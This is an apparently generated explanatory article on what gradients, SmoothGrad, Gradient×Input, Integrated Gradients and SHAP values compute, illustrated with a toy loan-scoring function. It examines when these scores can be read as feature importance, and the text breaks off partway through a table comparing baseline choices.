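# Gradients and SHAP values: what they compute, and when they can be read as feature importance

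## Decision functions, feature scores and the word "importance"

A feature score is a number that summarises how one input to a machine-learning model relates to the model's output. Gradients and SHAP values are two of the most common kinds. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) value is one input's share of the difference between a prediction and a reference prediction, usually an average. Researchers call both "feature importance", and readers take them to explain, for example, why a bank's model gave an applicant a low score. Whether they do depends on what each score measures and on what the reader means by "important".

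### Models as functions

To score a trained model's features, we treat the model as a mathematical function f. The input x = (x1, ..., xd) is a list of d numbers, and each coordinate is a feature, such as an applicant's income, the brightness of a pixel, or a 0 or 1 that marks whether a word occurs in a text. The output f(x) is one number, such as a credit score or the probability of a disease. The function f is usually called the decision function, after classifiers that decide between two classes by comparing f(x) with a threshold. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), a mathematical study of another explanation method called LIME, also treats the model as a function and makes no assumption about how f arose.

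A score for income in a loan model describes how the model's output depends on income, not whether richer people repay their loans. Whether they repay is a fact about borrowers and would stay the same if the bank changed its model.

Many models also produce more than one number, so someone has to choose which one to call f. An image classifier typically computes a raw score for every class and converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) generated images that a network would rate highly for a given class. It used the raw score because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. Images generated using the probability were less clear. Other classifiers return only a label, with no score that a user can inspect. For these, *How to Explain Individual Classification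 Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) fitted a second, smooth classifier to reproduce the labels and explained that classifier instead. Such an explanation is reliable only to the extent that the second classifier matches the original near the point being explained.

### Local and global scores

A local score concerns one prediction. A global score concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

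*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with a local example, a model's prediction of whether one passenger survived the sinking of the Titanic. The overall survival rate is 32%, and the model predicts a 67% chance of survival for this passenger. Being female accounts for the increase. Her third-class ticket lowers the prediction, and being an adult lowers it slightly. The same three features would receive quite different scores for a man in first class.

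Local and global scores can disagree without either being wrong. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier on points in a plane, where one class fills a right-angled triangle and the other surrounds it. Over the whole dataset, the two coordinates are equally important for telling the classes apart. Both also matter for individual points near the long side of the triangle and at its corners. Near either of the short sides, however, the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate, which a global ranking does not show. Local scores for the same feature can also differ in sign. Baehrens and colleagues also analysed iris flowers, where one species has smaller petals than *Iris versicolor* and another has larger ones. Averaging the explanations for these two species could give petal size a score near zero, even though it distinguishes both from *Iris versicolor*.

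Much of the work on explanation takes the local view because, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out, no simple model can fit a complicated f everywhere, but one may fit it near a single point. People who want a global score often build it from local ones. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), a study of drug-carrying particles, is typical of current practice. It computed SHAP values on a held-out test set, averaged their absolute values for each feature and called the result "global feature importance". It did this for three models and used the scores to build a consensus ranking of the features. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative values from cancelling, as they would in the iris example, but it also discards whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

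### Where the two scores come from

Baehrens and colleagues proposed using the gradient to explain single predictions. For a two-class classifier, their "explanation vector" is the gradient of the probability of the positive class at the input being explained. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the absolute value shows how strongly.

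Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score of a class. They began with a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and wrote that the size of a weight "defines the importance" of its pixel. Because a deep network is not linear, they approximated it near the given image with a linear function whose weights are the partial derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. They then applied the word "importance" to these derivatives as well. Unlike the weights of a linear model, which are the same for every image, the derivatives describe how the score changes only very close to the given image.

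The result, which they called a saliency map, shows the absolute size of the derivative at each pixel and takes one backward pass through the network to compute. They tested the maps on a competition task in which a program must draw a box around the object in a picture. Their network had learned from class labels alone, without location data, and the boxes they derived from its maps had an error rate of 46.4%. The winning entry, which did learn from location data, had an error rate of 29.9%. The maps therefore carried information about where objects are. However, the boxes also depended on a colour-based segmentation step applied after the maps were computed, and a well-placed box does not establish that the network relied on the pixels inside it.

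SHAP values come from cooperative game theory, which studies situations in which any group of players, called a coalition, can obtain a certain worth by acting together. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked in *A value for n-person games* what the prospect of playing such a game is worth to each player. He stated three axioms and showed that exactly one rule satisfies them. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described the value this rule gives a player as the player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random. Because these values add up to what all the players can obtain together, the rule can also be used to divide a joint gain.

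Shapley's paper adopted assumptions from earlier game theory, including that utility is objective and transferable between players. The mathematics requires only a number for each coalition, so it applies to any function that assigns one. But the assumptions about utility have no obvious counterpart when the "players" are features such as an applicant's income and savings.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to individual predictions. The players are the feature values of one input, and they divide the difference between the prediction for that input and the prediction expected when none of the values are known. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted to fix a defect in earlier methods, which hid one feature at a time and recorded how far the prediction moved. Suppose the model computes "x1 OR x2" and both inputs are 1. Hiding either input leaves the answer at 1, because the other input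 guarantees it, so both features receive a score of zero even though nothing else produced the answer. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead considered every subset of known features. With neither input known, the chance of a 1 is 3/4, so the difference to explain is 1/4, and by symmetry each input receives 1/8.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the approach SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They credit three earlier methods that already used Shapley's formula, including one by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Their own contribution was to describe several explanation methods as members of one family, in which a prediction equals a constant plus one term per feature, and to show that only the Shapley values satisfy a set of conditions that they considered desirable. They wrote that SHAP gives each feature an "importance value" for a particular prediction and proposed SHAP values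 as a unified measure of feature importance, and this vocabulary has remained in use. *MinShap* (2026), which proposes a variant of the method, describes Shapley values as among the most widely used approaches to feature attribution, which means dividing an output difference among the features.

### The quantity, the algorithm and the reading

Gradients and SHAP values come from different fields and rest on different arguments, but they are objects of the same mathematical type. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, call this type a "statistic of a function". An ordinary statistic, such as the mean or the median, reduces a dataset to one number or a few. A statistic of a function does the same to a model. Formally it is a rule F that takes three things, namely a function f, a probability distribution D over inputs and a point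 x, and returns a vector of k numbers:

F(f, D, x) = (F1, ..., Fk).

Gradients and SHAP values both give one number per feature, so k equals d. The gradient depends only on f and x. A SHAP value also depends on D, so it can change when the data change, even if the model and the applicant stay the same. Neither depends on the model's internal structure, so two networks with different weights that compute the same function have the same gradients and, given the same D, the same SHAP values. Bordt and colleagues note that this is not true of every explanation method for neural networks.

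The definition is deliberately broad. It also covers a model's error rate, measures of fairness, and the nearest input that would receive a different label. It doesn't require the numbers to be useful, so it helps to distinguish three things when someone presents a feature score.

One is the quantity itself, the value of F for a given f, D and x. Another is the algorithm that computes or estimates it. (Bordt and colleagues use "algorithm" for the function that a procedure implements, which doesn't separate the two.) The difference hardly matters for gradients, since the standard procedure for neural networks is exact up to rounding. It matters a great deal for SHAP values, because an exact calculation in general has to cover every subset of the features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore estimated the values by sampling. Lundberg and Lee proposed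 several approximations, the best known of which is Kernel SHAP, which uses a weighted linear regression. More samples can improve a poor estimate, but they don't help if the quantity is the wrong one for the question.

A reader then draws a claim from the number, such as "income mattered most for this applicant". Garreau and von Luxburg took a similar step. They proved that, when f is linear, the average coefficients that LIME returns are proportional to the partial derivatives of f, and they concluded that LIME highlights important features. That conclusion also assumes that a feature with a large derivative is important, which the theorem does not establish. Many people would accept this assumption for a linear model with features in comparable units, but it is much less obvious for a function with bends and interactions. Bordt and colleagues hold that a statistic needs a clear link to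 an intuitive question before anyone can rely on it in practice.

### A loan score

A small example makes the differences visible. Suppose a lender scores applicants with the function

f(x) = min(x1, 5) + 2·x2·x3.

| | Meaning | Values in the data | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | income, in tens of thousands of dollars | 2, 4, 6 or 8, equally likely | 8 | 4 |
| x2 | steady job (1 = yes) | 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 1 |
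| x3 | savings (1 = yes) | 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 1 |
| x4 | second income record | always equal to x1 | 8 | 4 |
| f(x) | loan score | mean 4.5 | 7 | 6 |

Income, job and savings are independent of one another. The score rises by one point for every $10,000 of income up to $50,000, and income above that adds nothing. An applicant with both a steady job and savings gets two more points, but having only one of them adds nothing. The capped incomes contribute 2, 4, 5 and 5 points, an average of 4. One applicant in four has both a job and savings, which adds half a point on average, so the mean score is 4.5.

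The fourth feature, x4, does not appear in the formula. *Null importance* (2026), a preprint on what it can mean for a feature not to matter, calls such a feature a "global functional null" because one can write f without it. In the data, however, x4 is a perfect copy of x1, so somebody who saw only the applicants and their scores could not tell which of the two income records the lender uses.

Income supplies five of applicant A's seven points, but A would still have seven points with an income of $60,000 instead of $80,000. Losing either the steady job or the savings alone would lower the score to 5. A loan officer who wants to know why A did better than the average applicant and an applicant who wants to know what to protect could therefore name different features as the most important.

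## What a gradient computes

### Slope and linear approximation

A partial derivative compares the change in a function's output with the change in one input, for smaller and smaller changes. For feature i it is the limit

∂f/∂xi = lim (h → 0) [f(x1, ..., xi + h, ..., xd) − f(x1, ..., xi, ..., xd)] / h,

provided that the ratio settles on the same number for positive and negative h. The gradient, written ∇f(x), is the list of all d partial derivatives at the point x.

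The gradient also gives a linear approximation of f near x. If each feature i changes by an amount δi, then

f(x + δ) = f(x) + (∂f/∂x1)·δ1 + ... + (∂f/∂xd)·δd + r(δ),

where r(δ) is the error. When f is differentiable at x, the error shrinks faster than the change does, so that r(δ) divided by the length of δ tends to zero. No other list of slopes has this property, and in this sense the gradient is the best linear approximation at x. Taylor's theorem adds that, for a function with continuous second derivatives, the error is at most proportional to the square of a small step. How large it is depends on how quickly the slopes themselves change.

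*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) traces the practice of explaining networks with gradients to Taylor's theorem, but notes that the underlying assumption usually fails for functions as complex as neural networks. The approximation is accurate only for small enough steps, and how small depends on the curvature of f, which users rarely know. Explaining why an applicant scored 7 when the average is 4.5 may involve a much larger step.

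### One backward pass

Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes the slopes for training neural networks, finds the slopes for all features together by applying the chain rule backwards from the output. Estimating them by changing each feature slightly and running the model again would take many more runs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so it would need 150,529 runs, including one on the unchanged image.

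To calculate the loan score, a program computes a = min(x1, 5) and b = x2·x3, and then f = a + 2b. The slope of f is 1 with respect to a and 2 with respect to b. Backpropagation multiplies these by the slopes of a and b with respect to the features. The slope of b with respect to x2 is x3, so ∂f/∂x2 = 2·x3, and similarly ∂f/∂x3 = 2·x2. The slope of a with respect to x1 is 1 below the cap of 5 and 0 above it, and ∂f/∂x1 has the same values. No operation uses x4, so ∂f/∂x4 = 0. The backward pass processes each operation once, however many features there are, and typically takes no more computation than a few evaluations of f.

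Meteorologists used the same quantity long before neural networks could forecast the weather. A forecaster may want to know how tomorrow's pressure in one place depends on today's temperature and wind everywhere else. The Glossary of Meteorology defines *adjoint sensitivity* as the gradient of a single-number measure of a forecast with respect to the model's initial conditions, boundary conditions and parameters. An adjoint model computes this gradient by carrying slopes back from the forecast time to the starting time. *What Is an Adjoint Model?* (Errico, 1997) recommended it as more efficient and direct than perturbing the inputs and rerunning the forecast. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a network's gradient as the machine-learning analogue of adjoint sensitivity.

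Neural networks have made the calculation much easier. For a physical model, scientists had to derive and program the adjoint by hand or use perturbed runs instead. For a neural model, a single call to standard software is enough (*Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models*, 2025). *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) differentiated the forecast error of GraphCast, a neural weather model, with respect to the starting state of the atmosphere, then adjusted that state to reduce the error, recomputing the gradient at every iteration.

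According to lecture slides from NASA, one perturbed run gives the exact effect of one change on every aspect of the forecast, while one adjoint run gives linear estimates of the effect of every possible change on one aspect. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) relates the adjoint to automatic differentiation, the software technique that includes backpropagation. The adjoint corresponds to running automatic differentiation backwards, and the "tangent linear model", which estimates the effect of one input change on all the outputs, corresponds to running it forwards.

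### The gradients of the two applicants

Applicant A has the gradient (0, 2, 2, 0). Applicant B, who differs only in income (4 instead of 8), has the gradient (1, 2, 2, 0).

The slope of A's score with respect to income is zero, although income supplies five of A's seven points. This is called saturation. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) notes that a feature may have a strong effect globally but a small derivative locally. The zero correctly shows that a slightly higher or lower income would not change A's score, but it doesn't measure how much of the score comes from income. Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up slopes between a baseline and the input, was a response to this problem.

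For B, the slope is 1. If B's income rose from 4 to 8, the linear approximation would give a gain of 4 points, but the true gain is 1, because the score stops rising at 5. The approximation is exact only for the first $10,000 of the increase.

Adding the slopes can also give the wrong answer when two features change together. If A loses only the job or only the savings, the score falls by two points, which matches the slopes. If A loses both, the score still falls by two points, since A can lose the bonus only once, but adding the slopes gives a fall of four. For an applicant with neither a job nor savings, both slopes are zero, even though gaining both would add two points.

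A's four slopes add up to 4, which is neither A's score of 7 nor the 2.5 points by which A's score exceeds the average. The sum need not match either number, because a slope is a rate, not a share of a total. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (Langbein, Koenen and Wright, 2025) accordingly classes gradients as "output-sensitivity" methods, separate from methods that divide up a prediction.

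### Units and unseen directions

A slope has units, in this case points per $10,000 of income, so changing the unit of income changes the slope without changing the lender's decisions. If the lender records income in thousands of dollars, B's income slope falls from 1 to 0.1, while the job and savings slopes stay at 2. In units of $100,000, the income slope is 10, and income moves to the top of the ranking.

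A common remedy is to measure each feature in standard deviations, which multiplies its slope by its standard deviation in the data. The incomes 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a standard deviation of about 2.24, and the two yes-or-no features each have one of 0.5. B's slopes become 2.24 for income and 1 each for job and savings, which reverses the original order. Standardising makes features with different units comparable, but the result depends on who else is in the dataset. If the lender attracted applicants with more varied incomes, B's standardised income slope would rise even though neither B nor the model had changed.

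Moving the zero point of an input's scale does not change the gradient. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks for handwritten digits that compute the same function, one receiving pixels coded from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradient maps were identical, but maps that multiply the gradient by the input differed when the reference point stayed at zero.

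A partial derivative also describes a change in one feature with all the others fixed, and such a change may never occur. The slope for x1 in the loan example concerns an applicant whose two income records, x1 and x4, disagree, and there are no such applicants. Suppose the lender used a different function,

fk(x) = f(x) + k·(x4 − x1),

for some number k. Every real applicant gets the same score as before, because x4 − x1 is zero. B's gradient, however, becomes (1 − k, 2, 2, k). With k = 1, all of the income slope moves to the second record. With k = −3, the slopes for the two records are 4 and −3, so a higher second record appears to hurt. Only their sum, the slope for both records rising together, stays at 1.

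The training procedure determines which of these functions the lender gets. Images have a milder version of this problem. Neighbouring pixels usually vary together, so photographs contain little information about how the output should change when a single pixel changes alone.

### Which output

The gradient also depends on which output f stands for. Langbein and colleagues worked with models that predict a patient's chance of surviving past each of a series of times, so they computed a separate gradient for each time. Even if a feature multiplies the risk by the same factor at every time, its effect on the survival probability generally varies over time. Higgs and colleagues note that researchers often reduce a large forecast to one number, such as a regional average, before differentiating. This saves computation but can hide structure that separate gradients would show.

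For classifiers, the usual choice is between a raw score and a probability. Most networks convert raw scores z1, ..., zn into probabilities with the softmax function,

pc = exp(zc) / [exp(z1) + ... + exp(zn)].

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive how the two kinds of slope are related. For a feature x, their result is equivalent to

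∂pc/∂x = pc·[∂zc/∂x − (p1·∂z1/∂x + ... + pn·∂zn/∂x)].

The slope of a class's probability is therefore the probability times the amount by which the class's raw-score slope exceeds the probability-weighted average of all the raw-score slopes. If a brighter pixel raises every raw score at the same rate K, the class's raw-score slope is K, which may be large, but its probability slope is zero.

With two classes, the formula reduces to p(1 − p) times the difference between the raw-score slopes. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.001 when p = 0.999, so a pixel with the same effect on the raw scores has a probability slope about 250 times smaller in the second case. *Null importance* illustrates this with ten images of the digit zero, the five that a network classified most confidently and the five for which it gave the correct class the lowest probability. The gradient maps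 for the confident predictions were close to zero because small changes to the pixels would barely change the probability, but a reader could mistake such a map for evidence that no pixel mattered.

### Adding a function to every raw score

Raw scores avoid the vanishing slopes but have a problem of their own, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, demonstrated with a short derivation. Take any function g(x) and add it to the raw score of every class. The new probability of class c is

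exp(zc + g) / [exp(z1 + g) + ... + exp(zn + g)] = exp(g)·exp(zc) / (exp(g)·[exp(z1) + ... + exp(zn)]) = pc.

The factor exp(g) cancels, so the probabilities don't change for any input. But the gradient of the raw score changes from ∇zc to ∇zc + ∇g.

Since g can be any differentiable function, one can choose it to turn the gradient map for class c into any picture v. Setting g(x) = v1·x1 + ... + vd·xd − zc(x) makes the new raw score for class c equal to v1·x1 + ... + vd·xd, whose gradient is v for every input.

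*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) showed that this can happen in a working image classifier. It altered VGG19, a standard network, without changing its probabilities, then applied Grad-CAM, which builds heatmaps from the slopes at an inner layer. The heatmaps based on raw scores were strongly distorted, while those based on probabilities stayed the same.

Both sets of raw-score gradients are correct, because the old and new raw scores are different functions with different slopes. But it is a mistake to read a map of one class's raw score as an explanation of the classification, which is identical in the two networks. The difference between two raw scores, such as zcat − zdog, has the same gradient in both networks because g cancels.

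Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using raw-score gradients for interpretation. Lerma and Lucas also generally prefer probabilities, but they make an exception for methods affected by vanishing gradients. Simonyan and colleagues avoided probabilities because a class's probability also changes with the scores of the other classes. Whether that is a defect depends on the question. Someone asking why the network preferred "cat" to "dog" also needs to know about evidence against "dog".

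The maps from ordinary networks often pick out recognisable objects, even though raw-score gradients can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this happens because a raw score also acts as an implicit model of what images of its class look like, so its gradient points towards more typical images. To test this, they trained networks on small photographs in 100 classes, with extra training terms that made the implicit model fit the images better or worse. They set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's average pixel value and measured how accurate each network remained. The networks with the better implicit models stayed the most accurate.

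Those networks might have tolerated damaged images better, so Srinivas and Fleuret also used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to remove from the images given to one ordinary network. Gradients from the networks with better implicit models were better for identifying pixels the ordinary network could do without than its own gradients were. The experiments cover only small images and one type of network, but they cast doubt on treating a clear gradient map as evidence of what the network that produced it relies on.

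### Features that cannot change slightly

A steady job is either 1 or 0 in the loan data, so its slope describes how the score changes across values such as 0.99, which no applicant has. This is harmless in the lender's formula because, with savings fixed, the score is a straight line in x2, and the slope of 2 equals the difference in score between having a job and not having one. But the lender could replace x2 with its square. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, every applicant would keep the same score, yet the job slope for A and B would double to 4. For an applicant with savings and no job, it would fall from 2 to 0.

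The natural alternative is to switch the feature and record the difference in the output. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) distinguishes such differences, which are changes in the prediction, from derivatives, which are rates of change. For a yes-or-no feature, the difference has a clear meaning and doesn't depend on how the formula behaves between 0 and 1.

Words raise a similar difficulty. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the gradient has one slope for each number. Analysts usually reduce these slopes to one score per word, for example by treating them as a vector and taking its length. That length is the steepest rate at which the output could change if the embedding moved a short distance. However, there is generally no word a short distance away in the steepest direction. Replacing "good" with "bad" moves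 the embedding in a specific direction, by a distance over which the linear approximation may be poor.

The slope does not exist at a kink. For an applicant with an income of exactly 5, an extra dollar adds nothing to the score, but a dollar less lowers it at the full rate. The ratio in the definition therefore tends to 0 from above and to 1 from below, and software returns a value chosen by convention. Many networks consist largely of units that compute max(0, z), which has a kink at zero. An input rarely lies exactly on a kink, but even a small change to the input may cross many of them.

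Decision trees are an extreme case because their gradient is zero wherever it exists. A tree assigns the same output to all inputs that pass the same series of tests, such as "income above 3", so its output is flat between thresholds and jumps at them. Even if a tree scored applicants on income alone, A and B would both have a gradient of zero. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* cites earlier work that calls derivatives unsuitable for such models.

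### SmoothGrad

Slopes can also vary sharply over tiny distances. Srinivas and Fleuret describe a simple way to produce this effect, which can be applied to the loan score by adding 0.001·sin(10,000·x1). This changes no score by more than a thousandth of a point, but it can change the income slope by as much as 10, ten times B's original slope.

Smilkov and colleagues found large variation of this kind in an image classifier. They moved from one image to another that looked the same to a human, and the network classified every image on the way correctly. The slopes for a single pixel nevertheless changed considerably along the way. They suggested that this variation explains why gradient maps look speckled, and proposed averaging it out. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random Gaussian noise to the input n times, computes the gradient each time and takes the mean:

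SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n)·[∇f(x + ε1) + ... + ∇f(x + εn)].

They observed that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the input's range worked well and that using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged the averaged maps to be consistently more coherent than the plain ones. They judged by eye because they had no correct map to compare with, and a map can look more coherent without describing the network more accurately. They also acknowledged that the sharpening might have other causes.

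As n grows, the mean approaches the expected gradient over a neighbourhood of x (*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, 2021). For a continuous function with kinks, such as the loan score or a typical network, this expected gradient equals the gradient of a blurred function, whose value at x is the average of f(x + ε) over the noise. Unlike the plain gradient, SmoothGrad therefore measures how fast the average output around x changes when the whole neighbourhood shifts.

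In the loan example, the income slope is 1 below the cap and 0 above it, so its average is the probability that the noisy income falls below 5. With a noise standard deviation of 1.2, which is 20% of the income range, the average slope is about 0.80 for B and 0.006 for A. With a standard deviation of 3, it is about 0.63 for B and 0.16 for A. Averaging gives A's saturated income a noticeable slope only when the noise is wide enough to reach below the cap, and the size of that slope depends on the width the analyst chose. At either width, averaging removes the added sine wave almost completely.

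Averaging gradients over noisy inputs does not help with a decision tree, because every gradient being averaged is zero. Averaging the tree's output over the same noise does produce a function with slopes, but they come from the tree's jumps, which the gradients don't capture. The noise also creates inputs that never occur, such as applicants whose two income records disagree.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that Seo and colleagues concluded instead that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function. This is hard to reconcile with the equality above if it refers to the exact average. It could hold for an estimate from 50 random samples, which contains random error and need not vary smoothly from one input to the next.

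### Zero slopes and large slopes

If the slope for a feature is zero at x, we can conclude only that a small enough change in that feature alone changes the output by an arbitrarily small fraction of the change. The function f(x) = x² has a slope of zero at x = 0, yet any change in x from there, however small, changes the output. A's income score is flat nearby but not at lower incomes. The second income record has no effect anywhere. *Null importance* calls these cases pointwise, local and global functional nulls, respectively, but the slope at the point is zero in all three. To conclude that f ignores a feature altogether, we would need to know that the slope is zero at every value of that feature and every setting of the others, and that f has no jumps.

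A nonzero slope proves that f depends on the feature, and its sign gives the direction in which the output moves for a small enough increase in the feature. It doesn't prove that the feature carries information the others lack, as the family of functions fk illustrates.

A large slope does not guarantee a large effect. The sine wave produces slopes of up to 10 but never moves the score by more than a thousandth of a point. If a feature's slope never exceeds M in absolute value between two of its values, moving from one to the other changes the output by at most M times the distance between them. A single gradient gives no such limit because it gives the slope at only one point. A larger slope also does not make one feature more important than another. B's slope is twice as large for the job as for income, but losing the job and losing half the income would each lower B's score by two points.

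## From a slope to a finite change: Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients

To turn a feature's slope into a share of an output difference, we multiply the slope by the feature's value minus a reference value. The reference values for all the features make up the baseline, x', and the output difference to be split among the features is f(x) − f(x').

### Gradient×Input

The simplest way to do this uses the linear approximation at x. Setting the change δ equal to x' − x and rearranging gives

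f(x) − f(x') ≈ (∂f/∂x1)·(x1 − x'1) + ... + (∂f/∂xd)·(xd − x'd).

Each term on the right is one feature's share. If the baseline is zero for every feature, each share is the slope times the feature's value, and the method is called Gradient×Input. For a linear model the approximation is exact, so the shares add up to the difference.

Applicant A has the gradient (0, 2, 2, 0) and the values (8, 1, 1, 8), so Gradient×Input gives (0, 2, 2, 0). These shares sum to 4, but A's score is 7 and an all-zero input scores 0. Gradient×Input still misses the five points that come from income, because of saturation, and still counts the two-point bonus twice. For applicant B, the shares are (4, 2, 2, 0), which sum to 8 although the score is 6.

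### Integrated Gradients

Both errors arise because the slopes at x differ from the slopes between x' and x. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, gives feature i the share

IGi(x) = (xi − x'i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x' + α·(x − x')) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

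For A and a zero baseline, the line passes through the points (8α, α, α, 8α). The income slope is 1 until 8α reaches 5 and 0 afterwards, so its average is 5/8, and multiplying by 8 gives 5. The job slope is 2·x3 = 2α, which averages 1, and the savings slope also averages 1. The slope for the second income record is zero throughout. The shares are therefore (5, 1, 1, 0), which sum to 7.

Integrated Gradients attributions always add up to the output difference, f(x) − f(x'), a property called completeness. To prove this, let g(α) = f(x' + α·(x − x')), so that g(0) = f(x') and g(1) = f(x).

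1. By the chain rule, g'(α) = Σi (xi − x'i) · ∂f/∂xi (x' + α·(x − x')).
2. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x') = IG1 + ... + IGd.

The second line requires g to have no jumps, though it can have kinks. A decision tree's output changes only in jumps, so every share would be zero even if the two outputs differed.

Unlike slopes, the shares don't depend on the units of the features, because a change of unit that divides a slope by ten multiplies the feature's change by ten. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) calls the general property affine scale invariance, which also covers a shift of the zero point, as long as the baseline shifts too.

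Software replaces the integral with an average over a number of points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximated the integral to within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the shares add up to the output difference, and using more points if they don't. This check can miss errors that cancel. For applicant A, ten points at α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 give shares of 4.8, 1.1 and 1.1, which are all wrong even though they add up to exactly 7.

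### Other paths, and the Shapley value

The proof of completeness works for any smooth path from x' to x, but different paths give different shares. Suppose we first raise A's job from 0 to 1, then the savings. While savings are 0, the job slope is 0, so the job gets nothing and the savings get both points. If we raise the savings first, the job gets both points. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, choose a path that follows known causal links between features. A feature that f never uses can then receive credit for influencing one that f does use.

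Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line on grounds of symmetry. They call two features symmetric if swapping them never changes the output. If such features also have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, it seems reasonable to give them equal shares. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this for every function.

An average over several paths, such as the Shapley value with a single baseline, can guarantee it too. To compute the Shapley value, we switch the features from baseline to input one at a time, record how much the output changes at each switch, and average each feature's changes over all possible orders. For the job and savings, the two orders give (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average to (1, 1), the same as Integrated Gradients.

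The two methods agree on every additive function (a sum of terms that each involve one feature), because both give each feature the change in its own term. They also agree on a product such as x2·x3, where both give x2 its change multiplied by the midpoint between the old and new values of x3. The loan score is the sum of one additive term and one such product, so with a zero baseline both methods give A the attributions (5, 1, 1, 0).

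Integrated Gradients and the Shapley calculation disagree on x2²·x3 from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives x2 the integral of 2α·α, which is 2/3, and x3 the integral of α², which is 1/3. In the Shapley calculation, the feature that switches last receives the whole point, and each feature switches last in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2. In the lender's model, squaring the job indicator, which doubled A's job slope without changing anyone's score, would also change A's Integrated Gradients shares from 1 each to 4/3 for job and 2/3 for savings.

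Sundararajan and colleagues give another case, min(x1, x2) with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3). On the straight line x1 is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. They call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", but they object that the Shapley calculation runs the model on mixtures of input and baseline that may be unlike anything in the training data. Integrated Gradients has the same weakness, because the straight line also passes through inputs that are absent from the data, such as a photograph dimmed halfway to black or an applicant coded as half employed.

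### What the axioms determine

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, showed how closely three common axioms tie an attribution to the gradient. The axioms are completeness for a fixed baseline, sensitivity (a feature that never affects the output gets zero) and linearity (the attribution for a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions). Take a function with continuous second derivatives and write it as its linear approximation at some point x0 plus a remainder R. Completeness and sensitivity fix the share of each linear term at its slope times the feature's change, and linearity lets us add the pieces:

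φ(x, f) = ∇f(x0) ⊙ (x − x') + φ(x, R),

where φ is the attribution and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. With x0 = x and a zero baseline, the first part is Gradient×Input. Every method that satisfies the axioms is thus Gradient×Input plus whatever it assigns to the remainder.

How informative this is depends on the remainder. For x2²·x3 at (1, 1), Gradient×Input gives (2, 1) and Integrated Gradients gives (2/3, 1/3), so the remainder contributes (−4/3, −2/3). Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the remainder's attribution by L·d·M/2 when all features lie between 0 and 1, where d is the number of features, M is the largest curvature of f, and L limits how far the attribution can move when the model's outputs change slightly. The bound is tight when the model is nearly linear, but loosens as the curvature and the number of features grow.

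Integrated Gradients has no finite L. Suppose we change the earlier sine wave to 0.001·sin(10,000·(x4 − x1)) and add it to the loan score. The scores hardly change. But the two income records are equal all along A's path, which is where the ripple is steepest, so A's shares become (−75, 1, 1, 80), which still sum to 7. The Shapley value with the same baseline hardly changes, because it uses only the outputs of f, not its slopes. A limit on the curvature of f would rule out such ripples and let us bound the remainder for Integrated Gradients directly, but trained networks don't come with such a limit.

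### The baseline sets the question

Completeness holds for every baseline, so it can't be used to choose one. Applicant A's shares under Integrated Gradients vary with the baseline, except that the second income record gets zero for each baseline considered here.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Difference | Income | Job | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Applicant B | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
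| Average of each feature | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

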